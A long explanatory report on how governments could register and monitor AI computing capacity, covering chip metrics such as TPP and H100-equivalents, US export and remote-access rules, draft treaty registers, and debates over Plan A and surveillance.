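# Registering and monitoring AI computing capacity across clusters

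## What is AI computing capacity, and why would anyone register it?

AI computing capacity, or "compute", is the amount of arithmetic that a stock of specialised processors can do in a given time. Companies need a great deal of it to train an AI model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers by running huge quantities of data through it. They need more to run the finished model for users, which is called inference. A compute register is an official record of who holds compute, where the machines are and how powerful they are. Several governments want one for their own territory or exports, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) suggest an international one in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

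### From the chip to the data centre

An AI chip is a processor built to do very many simple multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the work of training and running a model. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which include the Hopper generation, among them the H100 of 2022, and its successor, Blackwell. Google designs the TPU, and Amazon has the Trainium. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, the H100's release price was $34,000 and an AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. Epoch AI counts roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by the five largest designers by late 2025.

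Manufacturers mount the chips in servers, commonly eight H100s to a server, and operators stack the servers in racks. Nvidia now delivers most Blackwell chips already assembled in a rack of 72, the NVL72, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025). Enough racks joined by a fast network form a cluster. Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are in different places.

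A data centre is the building, with its power supply and cooling. One data centre can house several clusters for different customers, and one cluster can stretch over several buildings, so a list of data centres would not match a list of clusters. A cluster's owner may also not be its user, since many AI developers rent. OpenAI reportedly gets most of its compute through long-term cloud contracts (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*).

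### Capacity and use

Capacity is the rate at which a chip can compute, and use is the total computing it does over time. The H100's capacity is its peak speed, about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, whether it is busy or switched off. How much computing it did last month depends on how long it ran and how often it was idle waiting for data.

The difference matters because regulators mostly worry about use. In mid-2026 the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of was for xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5×10<sup>26</sup> operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at peak 8-bit speed would perform that many operations in 29 days, while a cluster of 750 would need more than ten years. (Real runs take longer, because chips never sustain their peak speed and developers do some of the work with longer numbers, which is slower.) A developer can therefore enlarge a training run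 without buying more chips, by running it for longer. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an estimate that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute, with more chips and better chips making up the rest.

Whoever keeps a register of AI computing capacity has to decide whether to count a chip from the day it is sold or the day it starts running. Chips spend months in storage or unfinished data centers before they are used. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that at the end of 2025, buyers worldwide had bought the equivalent of 20 million H100s and had about 16 million running. This gap assumes a lag of one quarter between sale and operation, and a longer lag would widen it.

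### TPP, H100-equivalents and megawatts

American export law rates a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. According to Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*, TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, so without the bit length a maker could roughly double a chip's score by quoting its speed at half the precision. At 8 bits, the H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast, so its TPP is the same.

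Speed here means "dense" speed. Some makers advertise a higher "sparse" figure, which counts the calculations a chip can skip because one of the numbers is zero. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) warns that skipping tends to reduce accuracy and requires extra training effort. A holder who copied the sparse figure into a register would overstate the stock.

Aggregate TPP measures the computing capacity of a group of chips. Under US licensing rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, it is the sum of each chip's TPP. The US rule of November 2026 restricts remote access for companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries above 12 million aggregate TPP. At 15,832 TPP per chip, that is 758 H100s, or 95 servers. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) rounds the number of chips to about 750, and other press accounts round it to 760.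 The chips would cost about $19 million at $25,000 each, the average price implied by sales totals that Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave in late 2025.

TPP leaves out memory, although a chip running large models often spends its time waiting for memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the older H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, eased the licensing of chips such as the H200 for China in January 2026, it capped memory bandwidth as well as TPP (Federal Register, 2026). The gap between rated speed and useful work also seems to be widening. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, world capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

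Adding up TPP also ignores how the chips are networked. A thousand chips in one cluster have the same aggregate TPP as a thousand scattered over fifty offices, but the cluster is far better suited to training a large model. The November rule partly addresses this by adding linked data centres together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a whole.

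Researchers usually prefer the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For most chips this is TPP in easier units, and it also ignores memory and networks. The two measures differ for older chips that have no 8-bit mode, which score half as much in H100-equivalents as in TPP. H100-equivalents also depend on chip specifications, which can be uncertain or missing. For Huawei's Ascend 910B, analysts quote 16-bit speeds from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. For the 910C, You and colleagues found no published 8-bit speed and assumed it to be double the 16-bit one. An official record of Chinese capacity in H100-equivalents would rely on that assumption.

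Measuring computing capacity in megawatts has one large advantage: the power company meters electricity use, so nobody has to inspect the racks. As a rule of thumb, a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, network and cooling take the rest. But how much computing a megawatt supports depends on which chips are installed. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does roughly three times as much computation per watt as its A100, from 2020, so two sites that use the same amount of electricity can differ threefold in computing capacity. A limit set in megawatts also allows more computing each year, because leading chips become about 40% more efficient annually.

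A usable register would probably have to record the model and number of chips and calculate other figures, such as TPP and H100-equivalents, from those. Anyone could then redo the calculations when a formula changes. The power bill would provide a cross-check.

### Who wants a register, and for what

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Of the reasons for a register, enforcing those controls has the most law behind it. An export licence specifies where a chip is supposed to go, and a register would let officials notice when it is no longer there. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken at least 290,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts, companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the best chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on them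 in data centres elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand climbed the list of importers. A register for export control therefore now needs to record data centres' customers as well as the location of the chips.

A government may also want to know what its own AI industry is doing. Training a model leaves little public trace, but Sastry and colleagues suggest that a government could use compute data to estimate what each company will be able to build, and could receive reports of large training runs from developers and cloud providers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, describes a system in which the developer notifies its government or an international body before a large run, and the company renting out the chips confirms the notice before granting access. A list of who holds the chips would be a poor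 guide to the industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, so most of the entries would be unrelated to those three developers.

The most ambitious use of a register is to verify an agreement between rival states to limit AI. The Scientific Advisory Board expects verification to detect breaches, deter them, and let parties that comply prove it. The register has to satisfy people who assume the other side is cheating. An export official can accept a record that covers most chips, but an accurate, incomplete record is worth much less to a treaty partner, who fears the cluster that is missing from it. The Board also warns that disclosing the location and size of a country's computing sites can reveal other strategic secrets.

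### Why chips, and how far the argument goes

All three purposes assume that chips are easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are files, which anyone with a copy can duplicate. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute has four properties that files lack. It is detectable, because large-scale AI takes thousands of chips in halls that use a great deal of power. It is excludable, because a government can keep a physical object out of someone's hands. It is also quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated in very few firms. The UN brief lists the same four properties and adds that compute is necessary and that the amount used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade.

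The best figures are for concentration in the supply chain. The Board estimates that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and three firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in its summary of the 2024 paper, compares this with the nuclear trade, where between 6 and 59 manufacturers supply each controlled dual-use product. It adds that fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were high-end data-centre AI chips. A register would therefore not need to cover phones, cars or games consoles, and Sastry and colleagues want to exclude small-scale computing to protect privacy.

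Each of these properties has limits. A gigawatt campus is hard to hide, but 758 H100s and their cooling would draw perhaps a megawatt and a half, which a factory or a hospital can match, so the US threshold is far below the scale at which detection is easy. Sastry and colleagues (2024) write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". That is true of a chip's capacity, but it is much harder to establish what computation the chip actually performed. Exclusion works by denying people possession of chips, so it does not stop them from renting chips over a network. Supply is concentrated, but Huawei builds its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025, which sales records from TSMC and Nvidia would miss. Their paper lists evasion and the growth of separate supply chains among the risks of its proposal, along with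 dangerous specialised models that need little compute.

### How capacity leaves the record

Capacity can drop out of a register in three ways. The simplest is what export officials call diversion, where someone sells or ships declared hardware to a place or person not authorised to have it. The register still lists the chips at their old location.

Other chips are never declared. A buyer may keep quiet about a purchase, or the chips may come from a factory whose sales no register covers. Neither case creates a false entry, so an inspector who checks every listed site will find nothing wrong.

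Computing work can also move while the chips stay in place. A customer barred from owning a cluster can rent one through an intermediary, and a developer that declares its own site and follows the rules there can do its sensitive training on someone else's machines. Counting chips cannot reveal either practice, because the count remains accurate. Remote access is already a large trade. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) estimates that it supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026.

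## What would a compute register record, and who would keep it?

A government that wants a register must first decide whether to list chips, clusters or buildings. Buildings are the easiest to list because they stay where they are, and the large ones need a power connection that somebody has to approve. But an operator can replace every chip in a building, or remove half of them, and the building's entry will still look correct.

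A list of clusters comes closer to what regulators care about, since developers train models on clusters, but a cluster's owner can rearrange its chips. A company that wants to stay under a limit of 1,000 chips can run two clusters of 600 and join them the week after an inspection. A register of chips would avoid this problem because a chip remains the same object wherever it goes. The register would be long, with roughly 20 million entries by late 2025, but if each entry gave an address, the keeper could work out which chips were in which clusters and buildings.

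### The case for counting chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking chips. They consider a government that has signed an agreement to limit AI training and wants to cheat. It would be unlikely to build one enormous campus, and could instead split the work among, say, twenty sites of 5,000 H100s each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, which would not make it stand out, since about 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts.

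A register of buildings would also include many that have nothing to do with AI. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, more than 80% of data-centre power went to work other than AI, though AI's share has probably risen since. Some of the buildings also housed classified government networks that no state would willingly open to foreigners. An inspector who got inside would still start by looking for AI chips, so it might be simpler to track the chips from the start. This is feasible because fewer than 20 factories can make them.

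Their conclusion is milder than their argument. They want governments to monitor both chips and data centres, and they think data centres alone may be enough for domestic regulation, where most companies obey the law. Monitoring both seems right, because the two lists fail in different ways. A chip register would miss a chip made in a factory that nobody monitors, but an inspector at a registered data centre might find that chip by accident.

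### One chip, from factory to scrap

Few proposals specify the fields of a register entry. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), includes a model treaty that does. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The table compares the fields a general-purpose register would need with those in their draft.

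| Field | What the keeper would use it for | In the draft treaty's register? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Matching the chip in the rack to the maker's record | Yes, where the chip has one |
| Model | Calculating TPP and H100-equivalents | Yes |
| Maker | Finding the shipping records that confirm the entry | No |
| Owner | Knowing who must answer for the chip | No |
| Operator | Knowing who runs the chip and who its users are | No |
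| Address | Sending an inspector | Yes |
| Date | Telling a chip in storage from one in use | No |
| Transfers | Following the chip from holder to holder | In separate notices |
| Retirement | Taking the chip out of the count | In a destruction certificate |

The draft leaves out owners because it makes governments responsible for every chip on their territory, whoever bought it. An export-control officer would need the owner's name before almost anything else. Unlike the table, the draft has a field for "interconnects", the links that join the chips. Without that field, the keeper could not tell whether chips were linked in a cluster or sitting in storage.

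Suppose TSMC makes an Nvidia B200 in Taiwan, and Taiwan accepts the treaty's rules. Monitoring would start during fabrication and continue while other firms add the memory, test and package the chip, and build it into a server. The chip would therefore be on record before any customer had it. Nvidia then sells it to a cloud company in Texas. At least 14 days before the move, the US government would have to notify the treaty's technical body, which must approve every transfer and may send someone to watch. Sales between member countries are presumed to be approvable. Once the server is running, the chip appears in the register that the United States submits and must update at least every 90 days. The 14-day notices matter because someone could move a chip a long way between updates.

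After a few years the cloud company buys newer chips and sells the old server to a firm in Malaysia. Both governments would have to agree the route and the handover with the technical body. If the buyer were in a country outside the treaty, the sale would be refused by default. When the chip finally breaks, it would stay on the register as a working chip until inspectors had certified its destruction, and the owner could not sell its parts without permission. Otherwise "broken" would be the easiest false entry to make, because an owner could write a chip off on paper and go on using it somewhere else.

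A chip's recorded history is reliable only if its identifier is genuine, and people can fake serial numbers. The identifier also has to belong to the chip, not the server, because technicians swap faulty parts, and a register of servers would lose track of any chip sent back for repair.

### From export notices to a treaty body

The proposals differ mostly in who has to report and to whom. One of the lighter ones, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, would have exporters notify BIS of exports and later changes of ownership. This builds on paperwork that exporters already do, but it depends on each new owner willingly coming forward. CNAS (2025) itself estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

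*Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, written by the research group Convergence Analysis before the 2024 election, examines a fuller American register. Makers would register each high-end chip, holders would report each transfer, and BIS would keep the record. The president could order this without Congress, although the group considered BIS too short of money to enforce it. The group also saw a legal obstacle, because American law has precedents for making American organisations report transfers of sensitive goods, but none for sales between foreign firms, such as one in Singapore and one in India. To cover those sales, the United States would have to expand a rule that claims jurisdiction over foreign goods made with American technology, and threaten to cut off anyone who refused to comply. The group expected allies to object.

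The group thought registration would be cheap because Nvidia and AMD had over 95% of the market for high-end chips, so the government would need to deal with only two or three companies. That share counted only chips for sale. Epoch AI estimates that Google held almost 4 million H100-equivalents of its own TPUs by the end of 2025, about a fifth of the world's AI compute. Sales records don't cover these chips, so a register today would have to bind companies that make chips for themselves.

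Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that chips keep logs of their work and that inspectors examine a sample of chips for signs of forbidden training. The register in this scheme is a chip-owner directory, which records which chips exist and who has them. Without it, the sample would be worthless, because an owner could keep the chips used for forbidden training out of the pool being sampled.

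The model treaty gives the most detail. It bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and further training of existing models above 10<sup>23</sup>, and it requires approval and monitoring for training runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. To enforce these limits, every government would have 120 days to find all the "covered chip clusters" on its territory, move them into declared sites and submit the register.

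A covered cluster is any set of chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s, which have an aggregate TPP of 253,184 under the US measure. The November 2026 rule on remote access starts at a TPP of 12 million, about 47 times as high. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they are networked to work together. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building would be at the limit but not covered, and adding a third would bring all three into the register. The memory test also covers smaller clusters of chips that TPP underrates, such as ten H200s.

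Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100s by working backwards from the training limits. Running at half their peak speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. They cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. A lower threshold would be safer in principle, but small groups of chips are much harder to find. Scher and colleagues say their thresholds are guesses and that 16 might have to be lowered to 8.

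A large data centre could stay in place under its current owner, provided that inspectors had access. Someone with a small cluster might have to move the chips into a larger building and use them over a network, as cloud customers do now. A Coalition Technical Body would keep the register and answer to a council that at first has two members, the United States and China, each of which could veto the body's decisions. The draft acknowledges that no government is ready to sign it, and it is hard to imagine one doing so within 120 days of any ordinary crisis. Still, the draft is useful for showing how much a register has to contain before two rivals could rely on it.

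### Plan A and its 98.5%

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the two countries make such a deal. The scenario is "a recommendation, not a prediction", and the recommended course is called Plan A. Under Plan A, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side can inspect.

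The fullest short account is Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the plan but speaks only for himself in the post. He calls the audited data centres "whitesites". Inspectors at the chip factories would check that new chips go only to those sites. To find existing chips, the governments would start with the giant data centres and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Alexander says the group estimates that this would find 98.5% of them. The equipment for monitoring work inside the sites would take another one to two years to build.

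The 98.5% figure is a forecast about a search that no government has tried, so it deserves less trust than its precision suggests. Its denominator is also unclear, because Alexander applies it to existing chips in general and, a little later, to China's chips. Those two readings differ widely, and the balance test shows by how much.

### The balance test

The most useful check on a register needs no inspectors at all. Every chip that a factory has made must now be somewhere, so:

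chips made = chips registered + chips in transit + chips retired + chips unaccounted for

The register's keeper can find how many chips are missing by taking the number a maker has shipped and subtracting those that owners have registered, those that shipping papers show in transit, and those certified as destroyed. Suppose a maker has shipped 100,000 chips of one model. If the register lists 91,000, shipping papers cover 6,000, and inspectors have certified the destruction of 2,000, then 1,000 are missing, and the keeper can ask the last recorded holders where they went. The test works because an owner who hides chips cannot alter the maker's records, but it fails if the maker helps the owner cheat.

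Public data are sufficient to attempt a worldwide total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Google held around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which puts that total near 20 million. The five largest American data-centre companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned over 70%, or more than 14 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, or a little more than a million. Everyone else, from smaller cloud companies to universities, had fewer than 5 million between them.

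On that total, 1.5% is 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough to fill sixty of the 5,000-chip sites that Scher and Thiergart describe. If those chips could all work as one cluster at half their peak speed, they would match the Grok 4 training run in about twenty days and exceed the model treaty's limit on training in under an hour. If the 1.5% refers only to China's own chips, the gap is about 15,000, a much smaller worry. The larger figure is safer to plan for, since a government building a secret cluster could buy smuggled chips as well as hide its own. Smugglers had already taken at least 290,000 H100-equivalents into China, nearly enough to fill the larger gap.

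Alexander reports that the people behind the plan think a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. That may be so, but a register that stayed 98.5% complete would miss more computing power every year as the total grew. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. If that continued through 2026, the world would have about 66 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, and the unregistered 1.5% would be nearly a million.

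Public data cannot show whether 1.5% is missing. Epoch AI estimates total sales and divides them among owners, using company accounts, analysts' figures and what it knows of big data centres. Total holdings therefore always match total sales, and a missing chip is counted in some owner's share. The estimates are also too imprecise to reveal a gap this small. The range for Google's own chips alone is 3.1 to 4.5 million, more than four times as wide as the gap.

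A real register would work better if it used manufacturers' shipping lists, matched chip by chip and model by model, but chips in transit would still be a problem. The roughly 4 million H100-equivalents that buyers had not yet switched on at the end of 2025 are thirteen times the 1.5%. Anyone with chips to hide could say that they were in a warehouse waiting for a building. Chips in warehouses therefore need their own entries, with an address and a date by which they should be in use, rather than a single unchecked total.

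### Chips sold before the register began

Registration is simplest for chips that leave the factory after the register opens. For older chips, the maker can name the first buyer, but the chips may have changed hands several times since, and nobody had to record those transfers.

Scher and colleagues argue against ignoring chips from before the starting date. With capacity growing 3.3-fold a year, those chips would make up about 30% of the total after one year and 9% after two. But the danger, they argue, comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and 20 million old H100-equivalents are just as useful for training when there are 200 million new ones. This is surely right for a treaty that bans large training runs. The absolute number matters less for export control, where officials aim to keep China behind, because old chips become a smaller part of what it takes to keep up.

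Voluntary reporting would not be enough between rivals, because China and the United States would each assume that the other was holding chips back. The draft treaty would therefore have governments require every holder of more than 16 H100-equivalents to report, and check the reports against distributors' sales records and the recollections of technicians who build data centres. Epoch AI's ownership data suggest that most of the count would be quick, since five companies could account for 70% of the world's stock from their own inventories. The last few per cent would take most of the effort. Inspectors would find it easier if the largest sites reported within ten days and smaller ones later, but the treaty proposal warns that this could also give cheats more time. A year of negotiation would create the same problem, because anyone expecting an agreement could move chips before the first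 count.

Finding chips that their owners have deliberately hidden is a different job, which depends on power use, informants and intelligence more than on records.

### Is a register mass surveillance?

Many readers of Plan A thought it would create a surveillance state. Alexander answered them later in July in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Under the plan, he writes, chip factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell a chip. Companies that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs and let someone verify the code they run. Eventually either government could halt the chips remotely.

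He compares this with the regulation of drugs such as Xanax and Adderall. In the United States, their makers and pharmacies already register and submit to inspection, and a database records each sale to a patient. Doctors find this a nuisance, and it sometimes contributes to shortages, but few people would say it has turned the country into a police state. There are fewer chip factories than drug factories, and they belong to bigger companies. He also notes that in January 2026 the Trump administration required chipmakers to check the identity of their customers, and of their customers' customers, with hardly any public protest. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the middle of American industries to around the 95th percentile for regulatory burden, but a chip expert he asked gave a range from the 20th to the 95th, so the estimate is very uncertain.

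This is a persuasive defence of a register. An entry like those in the table above would show who owns a chip and where it is, not what anyone has typed into a chatbot. A threshold of 16 H100s would exempt private individuals altogether. The January rules are a weaker precedent than Alexander suggests because, as he notes, they were part of a scheme to sell certain chips to China. Companies' willingness to accept paperwork in return for an export market is little guide to how they would respond to registering every chip at home.

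The reply is weaker on the rest of Plan A, which goes well beyond a register. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the real surveillance lies in monitoring what the chips do. Under the plan, governments could tap the optical cables in data centres and read the traffic as plain text. If most businesses come to run on AI, that would cover most of what businesses do. The plan promises that some consumer services would keep no record of conversations, but the firmest version of that promise covers only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, about 0.5% of the stock at the end of 2025. The essay also notes that either government could drop the promise without breaking the rest of the deal. One of the plan's authors replied in the comments that Plan A would still work with a much larger share of private use, and that the alternatives would leave AI in fewer hands. Alexander's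 post mentions the privacy promise but does not address the cables, so its comparison of the plan to a pharmacy's paperwork leaves out what the critics fear most.

He says even less about trade secrets. The number of chips a large company owns is hardly a secret, since Epoch AI publishes estimates for the biggest holders. The addresses of smaller sites are more sensitive, and so is the interconnect field, which could show a competitor how a company arranges its training clusters. Scher and colleagues list leaks among the costs of their proposed treaty. They would let sensitive sites rely on automated checks and receive fewer foreign visitors, although they acknowledge that other members might find this unfair. They cite as a precedent the START I treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement.

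A classified register would keep the data from competitors, but under these plans the other government could read it. American drug inspectors, by contrast, do not share prescription records with China. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's own estimate of the chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years is roughly 48%. If it did collapse, each side would still have a list of where the other keeps its chips.

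## What must operators report to governments now?

In October 2023 the United States set out to build something close to a register of AI clusters. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require companies to report the location and total computing power of any very large cluster they acquired, built or held. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry.

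The order covered clusters that could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, if the machines shared one data centre and a network faster than 100 gigabits a second. It did not specify the numerical precision of those operations. Reaching the threshold takes about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision, or about 100,000 at 16-bit, where each chip runs half as fast. Very few companies had clusters of either size. A company could also have avoided reporting by putting 40,000 chips in each of two data centres, because the order counted only machines in the same place.

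BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the duty to report clusters in the United States.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Five days before the revocation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had published a more elaborate scheme for chips abroad, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere in the world. The rule gave companies from the United States and 18 close allies an easier path and kept China and other arms-embargoed countries shut out. Most other countries each had an allocation of 790 million TPP up to the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule exempted small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year.

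Cloud companies could avoid the allocations by becoming "validated end users", which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved by name and with conditions. Operators from the United States and its close allies could keep no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside that group of countries. The most trusted operators had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips from one country to another, or before building in a country they had not already told BIS about. These notices would have made a partial register, because they covered some of the largest holders and tracked chips after the sale, which licences rarely do.

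BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. Until then, it stayed in the printed regulations. In August 2026, CustomsMobile's copy still included instructions for licence applicants to state the aggregate TPP of each item and to apply separately for each country with an allocation.

In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep applying for licences for chips meant for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. This requirement came before the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule did not affect it.

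### Selling H200s to China

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its controls on selling some advanced chips to China itself. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse license applications for these sales. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 is well within both limits, and AMD's MI325X qualifies narrowly, with a TPP of 20,919.

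Under the Federal Register text, the seller must certify that American customers have enough supply and that making the chips for China will not use up factory capacity that would otherwise serve those customers. It must also certify that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the total shipped for use in the United States. For example, a maker that had shipped 600,000 H200s to American users could send up to 300,000 to China and Macau.

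The buyer must also screen its own customers so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely, and the application has to list certain remote users. An independent laboratory in the United States then tests each shipment before it leaves. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the laboratory can choose a representative sample to test, and no company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country may control the laboratory.

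The laboratory confirms that the chips are as powerful as the seller claimed, but it cannot know where they will be a year later. BIS can compile a detailed file on each sale from this information, but most of the file describes the chips and the buyer's plans before export.

### Renting now counts too

For years BIS held that renting out computing power was not an export and so needed no license, because a customer who sends work to a distant machine receives no hardware, software or technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this view to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

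The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, largely abandons that position for advanced AI chips. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" throughout to comply with an executive order, but the chips are the same. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately while BIS collected comments for 60 days.

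Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

BIS applies the threshold to the computing power that these customers receive, regardless of the data centre's size. A site with 20,000 H100s that rents 700 of them to Chinese companies is under the limit, while a site with 800 that rents them all to Chinese companies is over it. Newer equipment reaches the limit with far fewer than 758 chips, and National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips or five NVL72 racks are enough. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer receive more than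 twice as much each year without a licence.

### Linked data centres

BIS adds up the access that covered customers receive across "linked data centres", the sites that work as one system, so an operator cannot get under the limit just by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. The term covers "digitally-linked infrastructure, not just physically-linked infrastructure", so the sites do not need their own cable between them.

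Suppose a cloud company rents a Chinese developer 400 H100s in Tokyo and 400 in Osaka. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP. The limit applies if the company runs the two as a single pool, which totals 12.7 million, but not if the sites are really separate. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computers that serve covered customers apart from the rest. That would be a sensible way to comply, though an operator could also use it to stay just below the limit.

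A larger gap arises when a developer rents chips from several operators. If it rents 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, it has 7,000 in all, but none of the ten appears to cross the threshold. BIS might argue that the developer had linked the sites itself if it joined them for one training run, but each operator and its chip suppliers would see only that operator's 700 chips.

BIS closes a different gap by counting access "for" a covered company as well as access given to it. Holland & Knight, a law firm, explains in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that this includes customers from outside China who train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. So a data centre in Europe with no Chinese customers could fall under the rule because of what one of its European customers does.

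### When a data centre will not describe its customers

BIS cannot inspect a data centre in Japan or Germany at will, so it relies on sellers. Under the November rule, a seller who wants to show it did not know of a forbidden use has to find out how the data centre screens its customers. The screening has to establish whether anyone in an arms-embargoed country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS wanted to stop companies from escaping the rule through spin-offs and restructuring.

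If a data centre refuses to provide this information, or can't, BIS treats this as a red flag. If the seller goes ahead without resolving it, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use. Suppose a server maker is selling racks to a Japanese cloud company, which won't discuss its customers because its contracts promise confidentiality. The server maker must settle the doubt some other way, apply for a licence, or drop the sale.

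Having chip sellers question buyers is a clever way to get information from companies that BIS does not regulate directly, because those companies need the chips more than they need secrecy. But the answers go to the seller. BIS expects the seller to be able to provide them, so officials can request the file on a particular sale. They do not routinely receive the files and cannot search them all for one customer's name. The seller also profits from the sale, which gives it a reason to accept doubtful answers, and even an honest seller can receive a false one.

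If a data centre starts serving covered customers above the threshold after its chips are delivered, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in the original export. Anyone who supplies the chips without a licence must notify the recipient of this in writing and keep a record of the notice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that there is no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad. National Law Review points out that data centres inside the United States seem to fall outside the rule because nobody has exported their chips, so a Chinese company could apparently rent a few thousand H100s in Texas without triggering the new control.

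### The 90-day period

Some data centres already exceeded the threshold when BIS published the rule. To continue, their operators must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The licence application works much like a report, since BIS learns from it that a particular site serves Chinese customers on a large scale.

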